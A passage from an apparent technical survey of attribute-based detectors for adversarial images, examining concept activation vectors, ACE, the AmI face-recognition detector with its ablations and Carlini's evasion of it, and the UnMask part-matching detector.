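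They also had to add a third answer, "information not visible", for 797 images, such as those where a microphone covers the mouth. A detector needs this answer too, because if it treats a hidden mouth as a missing one, it may flag an ordinary photograph of a singer.

### Attributes found by clustering

An annotated dataset contains only attributes that somebody thought of labelling. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, proposed an algorithm called ACE that finds candidates without such labels. It needs a trained classifier and some images of one class, and works as follows:

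1. Cut each image into pieces at three scales, with about 15, 50 and 80 pieces per image, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. With the 50 images per class that Ghorbani and colleagues used, this gives about 7,250 pieces.
2. Resize each piece to fit the classifier, run it through and record the activations at one layer.
3. Group pieces with similar activations, and discard any that lie far from the centre of their group.
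4. Score each group's importance to the class with TCAV, and return the groups with the highest scores.

People then have to work out what each group shows. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with 30 participants, using groups that ACE had found in an ImageNet classifier. In one task, they saw six image pieces and had to find the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Participants also described groups in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

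People can see that the pieces belong together and still disagree about what they show. This disagreement matters for a detector because the labels "person" and "face" lead to different expectations about a photograph taken from behind.

ACE is better at finding the features a classifier uses than the features an object must have. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important groups from images that the classifier had got right, it misclassified more than 80% of them. But for "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked as the most important group, above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. A detector that checked for jerseys would flag a photograph of a ball on a shelf, and an attacker could get past it by adding a jersey.

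They also placed pieces from a class's four most important groups at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the classifier assigned more than 80% of these collages to the original class. A detector that checks only whether the right pieces are present could make the same mistake.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, describes clustering and matrix factorisation as the two main ways to find concepts automatically. Matrix factorisation breaks a layer's activations into a small number of recurring patterns, which people then have to interpret, as they do with clusters.

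### Attributes proposed by a language model

A language model can list the attributes of a class without any images. For a hummingbird, the list might include "a long, thin beak" and "iridescent feathers". A vision-language model such as CLIP can then score how well each photograph matches each phrase. In principle, nobody has to label anything, and adding a class only requires another prompt to the language model.

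Somebody still needs to check the list, because the model may include things that photographs rarely show, such as a bird's song, or parts that related species share. A high CLIP score doesn't prove that the attribute is there, since Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP matches a huge range of inputs with a single phrase. Checking 312 phrases, the number of attributes in CUB, against 100 photographs each would take 31,200 judgments. At 1.2 cents each, they would cost only about $374, but a species expert or a doctor would charge more.

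### How to train a concept activation vector

Once designers have chosen an attribute and collected examples, they can look for it inside the classifier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* trains a CAV for "striped" in the following way:

1. Collect photographs of striped things as positive examples and random photographs as negatives. For some concepts, 30 positive images from a search engine were enough.
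2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer as a single list of numbers per image. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels gives 100,352 numbers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and take the CAV from its boundary, pointing towards the positive examples.
4. Test the linear classifier on images that it hasn't seen.
5. Repeat the training with other random negatives, typically 500 times, and reject the concept if the resulting TCAV scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

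The two checks at the end are necessary because almost any set of images yields a CAV. With 60 images and 100,352 numbers per image, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the images have nothing in common. In one layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but repeated runs showed that this score was spurious.

A CAV can also encode other features that the positive examples share. Kim and colleagues trained one on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures all showed pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits. To separate closely related attributes, such as brown and black hair, designers can use images of one as the negative set for the other. The resulting vector measures which of the two an image resembles more, but not whether the image contains hair.

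Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the choice of negatives can change the result a great deal. Their clearest case is PatternCAV, a simple type of CAV that is just the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negatives. If the positives come from a distribution with mean μ₂ and the negatives from one with mean μ₁, the CAV has mean μ₂ − μ₁ and covariance

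Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the negatives and positives, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and striped photographs averaged (3, 1). With negatives that average (1, 1), the CAV is (2, 0). With negatives that average (3, −1), it is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the first. More images make the covariance smaller, so the CAV varies less from run to run, but they don't change μ₂ − μ₁. If all the negatives come from one collection, the 500 repeated runs show only that the CAV is stable for that collection. Another collection could give a different, equally stable vector.

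Two other methods can have the same problem. Schnoor and colleagues prove that FastCAV, a newer method, gives the same direction as PatternCAV when the two sets are equally large, and that ridge regression, a common linear method, gives nearly the same direction when strongly regularised.

Schnoor and colleagues also demonstrated a worst case on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. By deliberately manipulating a CAV, they pushed the sensitivity scores of three classes towards signs they had picked in advance. They leave open how much the scores move under the choices researchers ordinarily make.

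### Changing the dataset and the number of concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how the choice of labelled dataset affects explanations of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They kept the network and the methods fixed and changed only the dataset, from Broden's ADE20k portion (19,733 images) to its Pascal portion (10,103 images). All images were benign.

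For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on ADE20k and another on Pascal. Both sets detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.920 on ADE20k and 0.881 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even "ceiling", which should look much the same in any room, reached only 0.267.

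The positive and negative examples both changed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. It also doesn't show that a CAV from one dataset would fail on the other, because two nearly perpendicular directions can each separate the same images. Testing that would require scoring the Pascal images with the ADE20k vectors. But because the similarity is low, a threshold set for one vector may not suit the other.

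The two datasets also produced very different labels for 60 of 123 individual neurons. One neuron was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A detector that altered the "horse" neurons could therefore alter different neurons depending on which dataset its labels came from.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained linear models to recognise concepts from the features of an ImageNet network, and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For CUB, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts "toilet" and "bathtub" scored 39.9% and 11.1%.

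This is a problem for a detector that looks for conflicts between attributes and labels. If the classifier recognises bathrooms more reliably than the detector recognises bathtubs, many of the conflicts in benign images will be the detector's mistakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. For "bathroom", that rule would exclude the five most important concepts in the explanation they examined. A network trained specifically to find parts might do better than their linear models, but its designers would need to show that it does.

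They also tested 125 participants from Mechanical Turk in four groups. Three groups worked with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, these participants ticked the concepts they saw, looked at the resulting scores for four scene classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct guesses of the network's answer | Median time per image |
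|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With four classes, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The concepts helped hardly more than the example images, given standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points in each group. When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts.

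That limit applies to people who label the images or review the alarms, while an automatic detector can check hundreds of attributes. Even for people, the study may make attribute-based detectors look better than they are, because it included only photographs for which the correct concepts pointed to the network's answer. A reviewer who gets an alarm has the opposite case, where the attributes and the answer conflict, and has to decide whether the classifier or the detector is wrong.

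### The questions of AmI's reviewers

The NeurIPS 2018 reviewers of the paper by Tao and colleagues raised several of these problems. One asked how designers should find the attributes that matter for detecting attacks. Another thought that attributes too broad or too specific might have no matching neurons, or only useless ones. This reviewer suggested adding and removing attributes, or replacing them with cruder ones such as the upper, middle and lower thirds of the face. If the thirds worked as well as eyes and noses, people's understanding of faces would have contributed little to the detector.

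One reviewer also noted that eyes, noses and mouths occupy separate parts of the face, and asked what would happen with glasses and beards. AmI identifies an attribute's neurons by swapping the attribute between faces and checking which neurons' activations change. Swapping a nose doesn't alter the eyes, but adding glasses covers part of them, so some of the neurons that change may respond to the eyes. A beard similarly covers part of the mouth and chin. To separate the effect of glasses from that of the eyes, designers would need pictures of the same eyes with and without glasses, and of different eyes behind the same glasses.

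The study by Wu and colleagues shows that glasses are easy to label, so the extra work would mostly be making these pictures. Beards would be harder to label, because 39.2% of the CelebA images whose labels imply a beard had none. A designer might also particularly want to include glasses, since attackers have used printed glasses to fool face recognition.

The same reviewer called the manual work a major weakness, while acknowledging that ten images seemed to be enough for faces. The work needed for a new domain depends on more than the number of images. Somebody has to choose the attributes, mark them, and find a way to swap them without changing anything else. Pasting one person's nose onto another's face is easy because the two noses are in roughly the same place. Birds in different poses would need much more careful editing, and so would retinas, where the editor would have to know what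 a realistic microaneurysm looks like.

### Selection criteria

One criterion for choosing an attribute is whether the network encodes it. Bau and colleagues test this by marking where in each image a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% (a unit is one channel of a layer). They then compare the marked regions with outlines people drew for each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Any score above 0.04 counts as a match, so if each covers 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough.

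Even with this low threshold, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, according to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). It adds that a match doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept, and that testing this would require removing the unit and seeing what changes.

A layer can represent a concept even when no single unit matches it. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which mixes the units but loses no information. The number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although a network could classify just as well from the rotated activations. An attribute may therefore be spread over many units, in which case finding it takes a probe or CAV rather than a search for single neurons.

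The table covers this criterion and four others. All the measurements in it come from benign images.

| Criterion | Status | What researchers have measured | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Tested for faces | Wu and colleagues: two people agreed on at least 95% of images for 12 of 40 attributes | Attributes in other domains are as clear as glasses |
| Relevant to the task | Partly tested | Ghorbani and colleagues: removing the five most important groups caused errors on over 80% of images | What the classifier relies on is also what the object needs |
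| Distinguishing between classes | Mostly assumed | Ramaswamy and colleagues: with concepts, people picked the network's answer out of four in about 64% of cases | The attributes differ for every pair of classes that an attacker might confuse |
| Separable | Mostly assumed | One of AmI's reviewers noted that its sets of neurons for different facial parts barely overlap | Overlapping attributes, such as glasses and eyes, also have separate neurons |
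| Encoded by the network | Partly tested | Bau and colleagues: units match some concepts, but a random rotation removes most matches | The network uses the matching units to reach its answer |

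## Experiments with facial attributes

Faces suit attribute-based detection better than most subjects, because people know them well and their parts line up from one photograph to the next. Tao and colleagues built AmI for VGG-Face, a widely used network that identifies the person in a photograph. In one example, a C&W attack makes VGG-Face identify the actress Isla Fisher as the actor A.J. Buckley, although her eyes, nose and mouth look unchanged. They argue that the network can't have based this answer on visible attributes, so it must have used neurons that represent something people don't perceive. If they are right, strengthening the neurons for visible attributes and weakening the others should change the answer for an attacked photograph, but not for a benign one.

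### How AmI finds witness neurons

AmI uses four attributes: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. A program called dlib outlines the parts of the face in each of ten photographs, and a person labels the outlines. Software could do the labelling too, but Tao and colleagues didn't want its mistakes to affect the test of their idea.

AmI then looks for witness neurons, which change when an attribute changes and stay still when the attribute stays the same. For the nose, it works as follows:

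1. Take one photograph as the base image and replace the nose with other people's noses, leaving the rest of the face alone.
2. Run the base image and the altered images through VGG-Face. For each neuron, record the size of the difference between its activations. Keep the neurons whose difference is above the median for their layer.
3. Copy the nose from the base image onto other people's faces.
4. Run these images through the network, and keep the neurons whose difference from the base image is at or below the median for their layer.
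5. Take the neurons that passed both tests as the witnesses for the nose.

Ten base images each produce a set of candidates, and a majority vote decides which neurons to keep.

The swap in step 1 finds neurons that react to the nose, but many of these may also react to other things. Ideally, a witness neuron would change only if the nose changed. Nobody can test this directly by altering a neuron and watching the face, but steps 3 and 4 can test the logically equivalent claim that if the nose stays the same, so does the neuron.

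Tao and colleagues also tried removing an attribute, for example by covering the nose with a black rectangle, and found that this didn't work well. They explain that covering a nose shows how the network reacts to whether a nose is there, whereas recognising people requires it to react to differences between noses.

Both thresholds are relative, so about half the neurons in a layer will change more than the median even if all the changes are tiny, and a neuron below the median may still change a lot. If the two tests were unrelated, about a quarter of a layer would pass both on any one photograph, or 128 neurons in a layer of 512. But no attribute had more than 19 witnesses in any layer. The majority vote accounts for some of the difference. The rest probably arises because neurons that react strongly to a new nose also react strongly to a new face around the old one.

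The counts also show that VGG-Face separates the four attributes much more in its fourth block than in its earliest layers. The first layer of that block has 512 neurons, of which 9 are witnesses for the left eye, 7 for the right eye, 10 for the nose and 19 for the mouth. The two eyes share five witnesses, while the left eye and the mouth share only one. In the network's first layer, the same neuron is the only witness for all four attributes, and in the second pooling layer the two eyes and the nose have the same three witnesses.

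For one of the reviewers at NeurIPS (2018), the biggest concern was how easily this idea would extend from faces to other tasks.

### How AmI alters the network

AmI makes a second version of VGG-Face, called the attribute-steered model, by changing the activations in each layer while the network processes an image. It does no retraining, so the weights stay the same.

It weakens a neuron that is not a witness if its activation v is above μ, the mean activation of the witnesses in the same layer. The new value is

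v′ = v · e^(−(v − μ)/(ασ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the witness activations and α is 100. Larger activations shrink more, but the effect is slight unless they are very large. A neuron one standard deviation above the mean loses 1% of its activation, and one that is ten standard deviations above it loses about 10%.

AmI strengthens every witness neuron. Its new value is

v′ = εv + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v,

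where min is the smallest witness activation in the layer, ε is 1.15 and β is 60. The first term raises every witness by 15%. The second adds more for larger activations, and β controls how quickly this extra amount grows. A smaller β means stronger amplification:

| Activation above the minimum | Multiplied by, at β = 60 | Multiplied by, at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.17 | 1.33 |
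| 3 standard deviations | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1.30 | 2.01 |

Because AmI does this layer by layer, each layer receives input that the previous changes have already affected.

AmI also alters the pooling layers, where activations form a grid, in a way that has little to do with facial attributes. It crops the grids of non-witness neurons and stretches them back to their original size, aiming to disrupt the features that an attack relies on. In the third pooling layer, for example, it crops a 28 × 28 grid to 24 × 24 and enlarges it again by interpolation. This might disrupt a faint adversarial pattern regardless of which neurons the designers had linked to facial attributes.

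Finally, AmI compares the answers of the original and altered networks, and flags the photograph if they name different people.

Tao and colleagues chose ε and β using 100 benign photographs that were not in the test set. They used no attacked images to build or tune AmI, so all the attacks in their test were held out. AmI would therefore have a considerable advantage over a detector trained on examples of each attack, provided that one setting works for all of them.

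### Results on seven attacks

Tao and colleagues tested seven attacks and made 100 adversarial images for each. Two of the attacks were visible, one using a patch and the other a pair of patterned glasses. They programmed the glasses attack themselves because its inventors had not released their code. Three more were versions of C&W, one for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. These five attacks were targeted, and they tested them with two false identities: the first name in the network's list and the name after the correct one. The other two attacks, FGSM and BIM, were untargeted.

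For comparison, they ran feature squeezing on the same images. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths it, then flags the image if the network's answer changes. Like AmI, it relies on disagreement, but it alters the image and doesn't use attributes.

| Attack | Detected by AmI (first name, next name) | Detected by feature squeezing (first name, next name) |
|---|---|---|
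| Patch | 97%, 98% | 77%, 71% |
| Glasses | 85%, 85% | 73%, 58% |
| C&W L0 | 91%, 95% | 68%, 65% |
| C&W L2 | 99%, 99% | 60%, 50% |
| C&W L∞ | 97%, 100% | 42%, 37% |
| FGSM (untargeted) | 91% | 36% |
| BIM (untargeted) | 90% | 20% |
| Average of all 12 results | 94% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 9.91% | 23.32% |

AmI did better than feature squeezing on every attack and had fewer false alarms, so the comparison doesn't depend on either detector's threshold. But feature squeezing was a weak baseline on faces. It flagged 20% of the BIM images, a smaller share than the 23.32% of benign photographs it flagged. Tao and colleagues suspect that it removes simple features that face recognition needs, such as fine differences in colour.

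The paper doesn't give the number of benign photographs, but all ten false positive rates in its results table correspond to whole numbers of images out of 343. AmI's 9.91%, for example, would be 34 photographs. With a test set of that size, the true rate could easily be about 3 percentage points higher or lower. With 100 images per attack, a detection rate near 90% is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

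### Which parts of AmI catch the attacks

Tao and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of AmI. Two found witnesses with only one of the two tests, either swapping the attribute or keeping it. One only weakened the non-witnesses, and another only strengthened the witnesses. Four others each left out the witnesses for one attribute. The averages below are over the same 12 results as before.

| Version | False positive rate | Average detection rate | Glasses detected (first name, next name) |
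|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AmI | 9.91% | 93.9% | 85%, 85% |
| Witnesses from swapping only | 20.41% | 94.7% | 97%, 97% |
| Witnesses from keeping only | 30.61% | 90.4% | 69%, 75% |
| Weakening only | 7.87% | 89.3% | 71%, 76% |
| Strengthening only | 2.33% | 57.8% | 16%, 19% |
| Without the left eye | 18.37% | 91.5% | 75%, 79% |
| Without the right eye | 18.08% | 90.3% | 73%, 80% |
| Without the nose | 27.41% | 93.3% | 78%, 84% |
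| Without the mouth | 20.99% | 90.6% | 74%, 79% |

The two-way search for witnesses reduces false alarms but doesn't catch more attacks overall. With swapping alone, AmI flags about twice as many benign photographs and detects slightly more attacks, including 97% of the glasses attacks. Tao and colleagues explain that either test alone produces too many witnesses, and that strengthening so many neurons changes the network's answers for benign faces too.

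Weakening alone catches 89.3% of the attacks. Strengthening the witnesses as well adds less than 5 points on average, with the largest gain on the glasses attacks. But the version with weakening alone also trims and stretches the grids. The trimming may account for much of the detection, since the weakening formula reduces a neuron's value by only about 1% when that value is one standard deviation above the witness mean. Tao and colleagues don't report testing weakening and trimming separately.

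Strengthening alone gives very uneven results. It catches 97% and 100% of the C&W L2 images, with a false positive rate of only 2.33%, but no more than 19% of the patches and glasses. The difference probably depends on how far each attack pushes the image into the false class. C&W minimizes the change needed to produce the false label, so its images may end up only just inside the false class, where a slight change to the network can change the label. Patch attacks don't minimize the change, so they can push the image further into the false class. The toaster sticker described earlier, for example, produced its false label with 99% confidence.

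If this explanation is right, AmI detects some attacks because their false labels are fragile, and almost any disturbance of the network might expose them, even one unrelated to eyes and noses. The table fits this explanation, because the witness sets vary greatly between versions, yet every version that includes weakening has an average detection rate between 89% and 95%. Picking the same number of witness neurons at random would test the explanation, but Tao and colleagues report no such test. Without it, the detection rates are weak evidence that the network's answers on attacked images bypass facial attributes.

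### Leaving out one attribute

Removing one attribute lowered detection by less than 5 percentage points in 36 of the 48 comparisons, and occasionally raised it. Tao and colleagues conclude that AmI is robust to the choice of attribute witnesses.

The false positive rate, by contrast, rose from 9.91% to at least 18.08%, and to 27.41% without the nose. If there were 343 benign photographs, false alarms rose from 34 to between 62 and 94, which is far too large an increase to be chance. For the service described earlier, with 10 attacks among 10,000 images, leaving out the nose would raise the number of false alarms from roughly 1,000 to about 2,700, while the detector would still catch about nine attacks.

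The likely reason is that AmI treats the neurons for a missing attribute like any other non-witnesses. If it weakens the nose neurons instead of strengthening them, the altered network will be worse at recognising people whose noses helped to identify them. This supports part of the theory behind AmI, because it suggests that correct answers depend on these neurons. The eyes made the least difference, perhaps because they share many witnesses, so removing one eye leaves some of its neurons in place.

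The detection rates in this test are hard to compare because the versions have different false positive rates. A detector that flags more inputs will usually catch more attacks. If designers adjusted the version without the nose until it flagged only 9.91% of benign photographs, its detection rate might fall well below 93.3%. So the choice of attributes may also affect how well AmI detects attacks, but this test couldn't show that.

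Leaving out an attribute had only a small effect on detection, except with the glasses. With the first name as the target, detection fell from 85% to between 73% and 78%, depending on which attribute was missing. Leaving out the mouth reduced detection about as much as leaving out either eye, even though the glasses sit over the eyes. AmI seems to need enough witnesses in total to catch this attack, almost regardless of which part of the face they come from.

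Some of the attacked faces had real glasses or beards. Tao and colleagues say that AmI still detected attacks on them, but they give no separate detection rate for these faces.

### Other people and other photographs

Two of the tests used the same network and witnesses on photographs from a different collection. None of these photographs was adversarial.

The first experiment tested how well the witnesses represent their attributes. Tao and colleagues trained a small probe for each attribute on the witness activations for 2,000 images from the VGG Face collection, half with the attribute and half without. They then tested each probe on 400 other VGG Face images and on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which shows different people from VGG Face. For comparison, they also trained probes on fc7, a late layer with 4,096 neurons that other researchers had regarded as a general description of the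 face.

| Attribute | VGG Face, witnesses | VGG Face, fc7 | LFW, witnesses | LFW, fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 94.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| Right eye | 93.5% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Nose | 98.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Mouth | 99.0% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The witnesses were more accurate than fc7 in every case, which is impressive given how few there are. But much of their lead disappeared with new people, falling from an average of 9.5 percentage points on VGG Face to 3.6 on LFW. For the right eye, the lead on LFW was one point, which is too small to be meaningful with 400 images. The nose transferred best. Removing it also caused the most false alarms, so on this evidence it is the best choice of the four.

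These probes predict whether an attribute is present. Tao and colleagues had rejected the black rectangle as a way of finding witnesses because it tests presence, whereas recognising a person depends on what the nose looks like. High accuracy here therefore shows that the witnesses respond to noses, but not that they carry the information VGG-Face uses to tell people apart. Predicting from the witnesses which of several noses had been pasted onto a face would test that better.

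The second test was the one on CelebA described earlier. AmI's false positive rate was 8.97%, close enough to the original rate that the difference could be chance, while feature squeezing's rose from 23.32% to 28.43%. Tao and colleagues picked 1,000 CelebA photographs at random, but neither CelebA rate corresponds to a whole number of images out of 1,000, so they may have excluded some. The person in a CelebA photograph may not be one VGG-Face was trained to recognize, but AmI still classifies the photograph as benign if the original and altered networks output the same wrong name.

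Tao and colleagues report no results on attacked images from LFW or CelebA, so AmI's detection rate on those datasets is unknown. The eye probes are less accurate on LFW, but AmI doesn't use them to make its decision, so it might miss more attacks there, raise more false alarms, or do neither. Tao and colleagues also give no results for a second face-recognition network.

### Carlini's attack

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Carlini generated adversarial images without taking AmI into account, and AmI detected 0% of them, which is lower than its false positive rate on benign photographs.

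The images differed from the originals by at most 0.01 at any pixel, or about 1% of the pixel's range. Tao and colleagues gave Carlini this limit privately. Their paper states neither a limit nor a threat model, which is an account of what the attacker knows and can do. Carlini notes that 0.01 is about a third of the limit in almost all earlier work, so the conditions were easy for the defence.

The detection rates of 94% and 0% differ partly because they were measured differently. Tao and colleagues made a fixed set of attacked images and counted how many AmI flagged. Carlini kept trying until AmI accepted an image, which took a median of 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.7%, and AmI would have rejected about 97% of attempts. So Carlini's result is compatible with a high detection rate per image.

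An attacker needs to succeed only once, though. A system that locks people out after a few failures would make Carlini's approach harder, unless the attacker could practise on a copy. That would be easy with AmI, because its code is public. Carlini also expected that an attack aimed at AmI itself would be much more efficient, but he didn't build one.

Carlini calls his attack oblivious to the defence. It did generate the images without using AmI, but it used AmI's output to decide when to stop. A zero-knowledge attacker would have no reason to keep trying after fooling the classifier, and so would have evaded AmI only occasionally, at about the rate Tao and colleagues reported.

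Carlini's result covers only faint changes, not patches or glasses, and any wrong identity counts as success. He doesn't say how many photographs he attacked. The result still settles the worst case for attacks of this kind. It also shows that AmI's figures don't hold against every attack within a distance of 0.01, which removes the basis for the earlier calculation from Tramèr's theorem. That calculation assumed the figures hold against every attack within some distance.

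### Changing the strength of AmI

Qian Ma, Ziping Ye and Shagufta Mehnaz repeated the original experiments and Carlini's attack in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They later withdrew this version, and a revised one followed in 2025. Their main finding is that AmI depends heavily on its settings, above all on β. They could not reproduce the published detection rates with β = 60, the value in the original paper, and had to choose a different β for each attack.

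This undermines the claim that AmI needs no knowledge of the attack. A working detector has to use one β for every photograph, because nobody knows in advance whether it contains a patch or a faint pattern. If designers choose β by looking at examples of an attack, that attack is no longer held out.

The choice of β also affects Carlini's result. The revised version reports three adversarial images that got past AmI at β = 60, but AmI caught all three when β was set to 5. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack with better settings.

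Lowering β seems to have a serious drawback, judging by their own counts of how often AmI flagged images that the original network still classified correctly. At β = 60, it flagged 10 of 4,251 such images, or 0.2%. At β = 5, it flagged 4,948 of 5,385, or 92%. This is unsurprising given the strengthening formula. With β = 5, AmI multiplies a witness activation three standard deviations above the minimum by 1.60, instead of the 1.20 it uses at β = 60, in layer after layer. The altered network then disagrees with the original about nearly every image, including the three adversarial ones. A detector that flagged images at random 92% of the time would have caught all three with a probability of 78%.

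These images were failed attacks, altered too little to change the network's answer, so 92% is not a false positive rate for untouched photographs. The 0.2% at β = 60 can't be one either, since it is far below the 9.91% that Tao and colleagues found, possibly because many of the images were versions of a few photographs on which the two networks already agreed. Still, a setting that flags 92% of slightly altered but correctly recognised faces would probably flag many ordinary photographs too. Testing this would require running AmI on benign photographs at β = 5 and at several values between 5 and 60, then plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate.

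The original paper reports false positive rates for AmI and all its incomplete versions, and for CelebA too, so Ma and colleagues are wrong to criticise it for not reporting them. It does not measure how those rates change with β.

Some of the trouble in reproducing AmI may come from software, since the revised version reports that the results also vary with the operating system and the deep-learning framework. Tao and colleagues published their original code for a framework called Caffe, along with images from all seven attacks, and later added a version for PyTorch. Two groups that use β = 60 may therefore be running slightly different detectors. Because AmI raises an alarm whenever two answers differ, a small numerical difference can change the outcome for a photograph that is difficult for the network.

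## Experiments with object parts

UnMask, the part-checking detector by Freitas and colleagues, does not change the classifier, so it has no equivalent of AmI's β. Designers mainly have to decide how large a mismatch between the expected parts and those in the photograph should trigger an alarm.

### How UnMask measures a mismatch

The part detector is a Mask R-CNN, a standard network for outlining objects, which Freitas and colleagues trained to outline parts instead. For each photograph, UnMask works as follows:

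1. The classifier assigns a label, such as "bird".
2. The part detector lists the parts it finds, F.
3. UnMask looks up the parts expected of that label, E.
4. It calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, s = |F ∩ E| / |F ∪ E|, which is the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.
5. It flags the photograph if the distance d = 1 − s is at or above a threshold t.

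If UnMask raises an alarm, it also replaces the label with the class whose parts best match those in the photograph.

One sentence in the UnMask paper reverses the threshold rule, so that a large distance means a benign image. The rule is correct in the paper's algorithm. *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning* (Xiong, 2021), a master's thesis that reruns UnMask, contains the same error.

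### Similar classes and a single threshold

The formula works well for a bicycle labelled "bird", because a bicycle has none of the bird's nine parts on the UnMask list. Cats and dogs are much harder to tell apart, because a dog has ten parts on the list (ears, eyes, head, legs, muzzle, neck, nose, paws, tail and torso) and a cat has all of these except the muzzle.

| Photograph | Label | Parts found | Similarity | Distance |
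|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked bicycle | "bird" | Wheels, frame and pedals | 0/12 = 0 | 1 |
| Attacked cat | "dog" | All nine cat parts | 9/10 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Benign dog, facing away | "dog" | All but the eyes, muzzle and nose | 7/10 = 0.7 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, UnMask flags the bicycle and accepts the dog, but misses the cat. The threshold would have to be 0.1 or lower to flag the cat, and UnMask would then flag the benign dog too. A separate threshold for each label wouldn't help, since the classifier labelled both animals "dog".

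If the part detector misses only the muzzle of a benign dog, the dog's list of detected parts is identical to the cat's, so no rule based on this list alone could tell the two apart.

### The photographs and the class sets

Only the 9,323 PASCAL-Part photographs have part labels, with 180,423 parts outlined in total. Freitas and colleagues merged the detailed labels into 44 parts, for example combining 18 kinds of leg into one. They used 80% of the photographs to train the part detector and kept the rest for validation and testing. The detector's mean average precision, a score that falls when parts are missed or wrongly reported, was 0.56 out of 1. Freitas and colleagues describe this as in line with Mask R-CNN's scores on other datasets.

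Freitas and colleagues took two classifiers already trained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and adapted them to the chosen classes with photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010 and ImageNet. They checked 9,236 ImageNet photographs and 6,592 Flickr photographs by hand. After comparing image fingerprints to exclude duplicates, they tested UnMask on the Flickr photographs.

The test photographs came from outside the training collections. The benign data still changed only slightly, because the classes were the same and the PASCAL VOC photographs also came from Flickr.

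Freitas and colleagues studied the choice of attributes by making four class sets that differ in how many classes they contain and how many parts those classes share.

| Class set | Classes | Parts | Parts shared by two or more classes | Flickr test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS3a | Car, person, train | 29 | 2 (6.9%) | 2,351 |
| CS3b | Bird, dog, person | 18 | 9 (50%) | 2,867 |
| CS5a | Bottle, car, dog, person, train | 34 | 8 (23.5%) | 3,179 |
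| CS5b | Bird, car, dog, person, train | 34 | 10 (29.4%) | 4,129 |

None of the sets includes bicycles, so the test leaves out the paper's main example, a bicycle labelled "bird". The sets also have no pair as similar as cats and dogs. The closest pairs are in CS3b and CS5b. A bird and a dog share six of their 13 parts, so a bird labelled "dog" has a distance of 0.54 if the detector identifies every part correctly. A car labelled "person" has a distance of 1.

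### Detection results

The best-known result is a detection rate of 96.75% with a false positive rate of 9.66% on CS3a, the set with the fewest shared parts. The attack was MI-FGSM (also called MIA), which works like BIM but lets earlier steps influence the direction of later ones, so its images fool other networks more often.

Given 2,351 attacked photographs and 2,351 benign ones, UnMask would have caught about 2,275 of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 227 of the benign photographs. For the service with 10 attacks among 10,000 images, it would raise about 965 false alarms, nearly as many as AmI.

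Freitas and colleagues ran two untargeted attacks, PGD and MI-FGSM, each with L∞ limits of 8 and 16 and L2 limits of 300 and 600 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. The attacker didn't know about UnMask.

The UnMask paper gives numerical detection results only for CS3a. For the other sets, it plots the detection rate against the false positive rate but gives no AUCs or rates at a particular threshold. The table therefore also shows how often UnMask recovered the correct class, which the paper reports for every set.

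| Attack | AUC on CS3a (DenseNet121) | Correct class on CS3a (ResNet50) | CS3b | CS5a | CS5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
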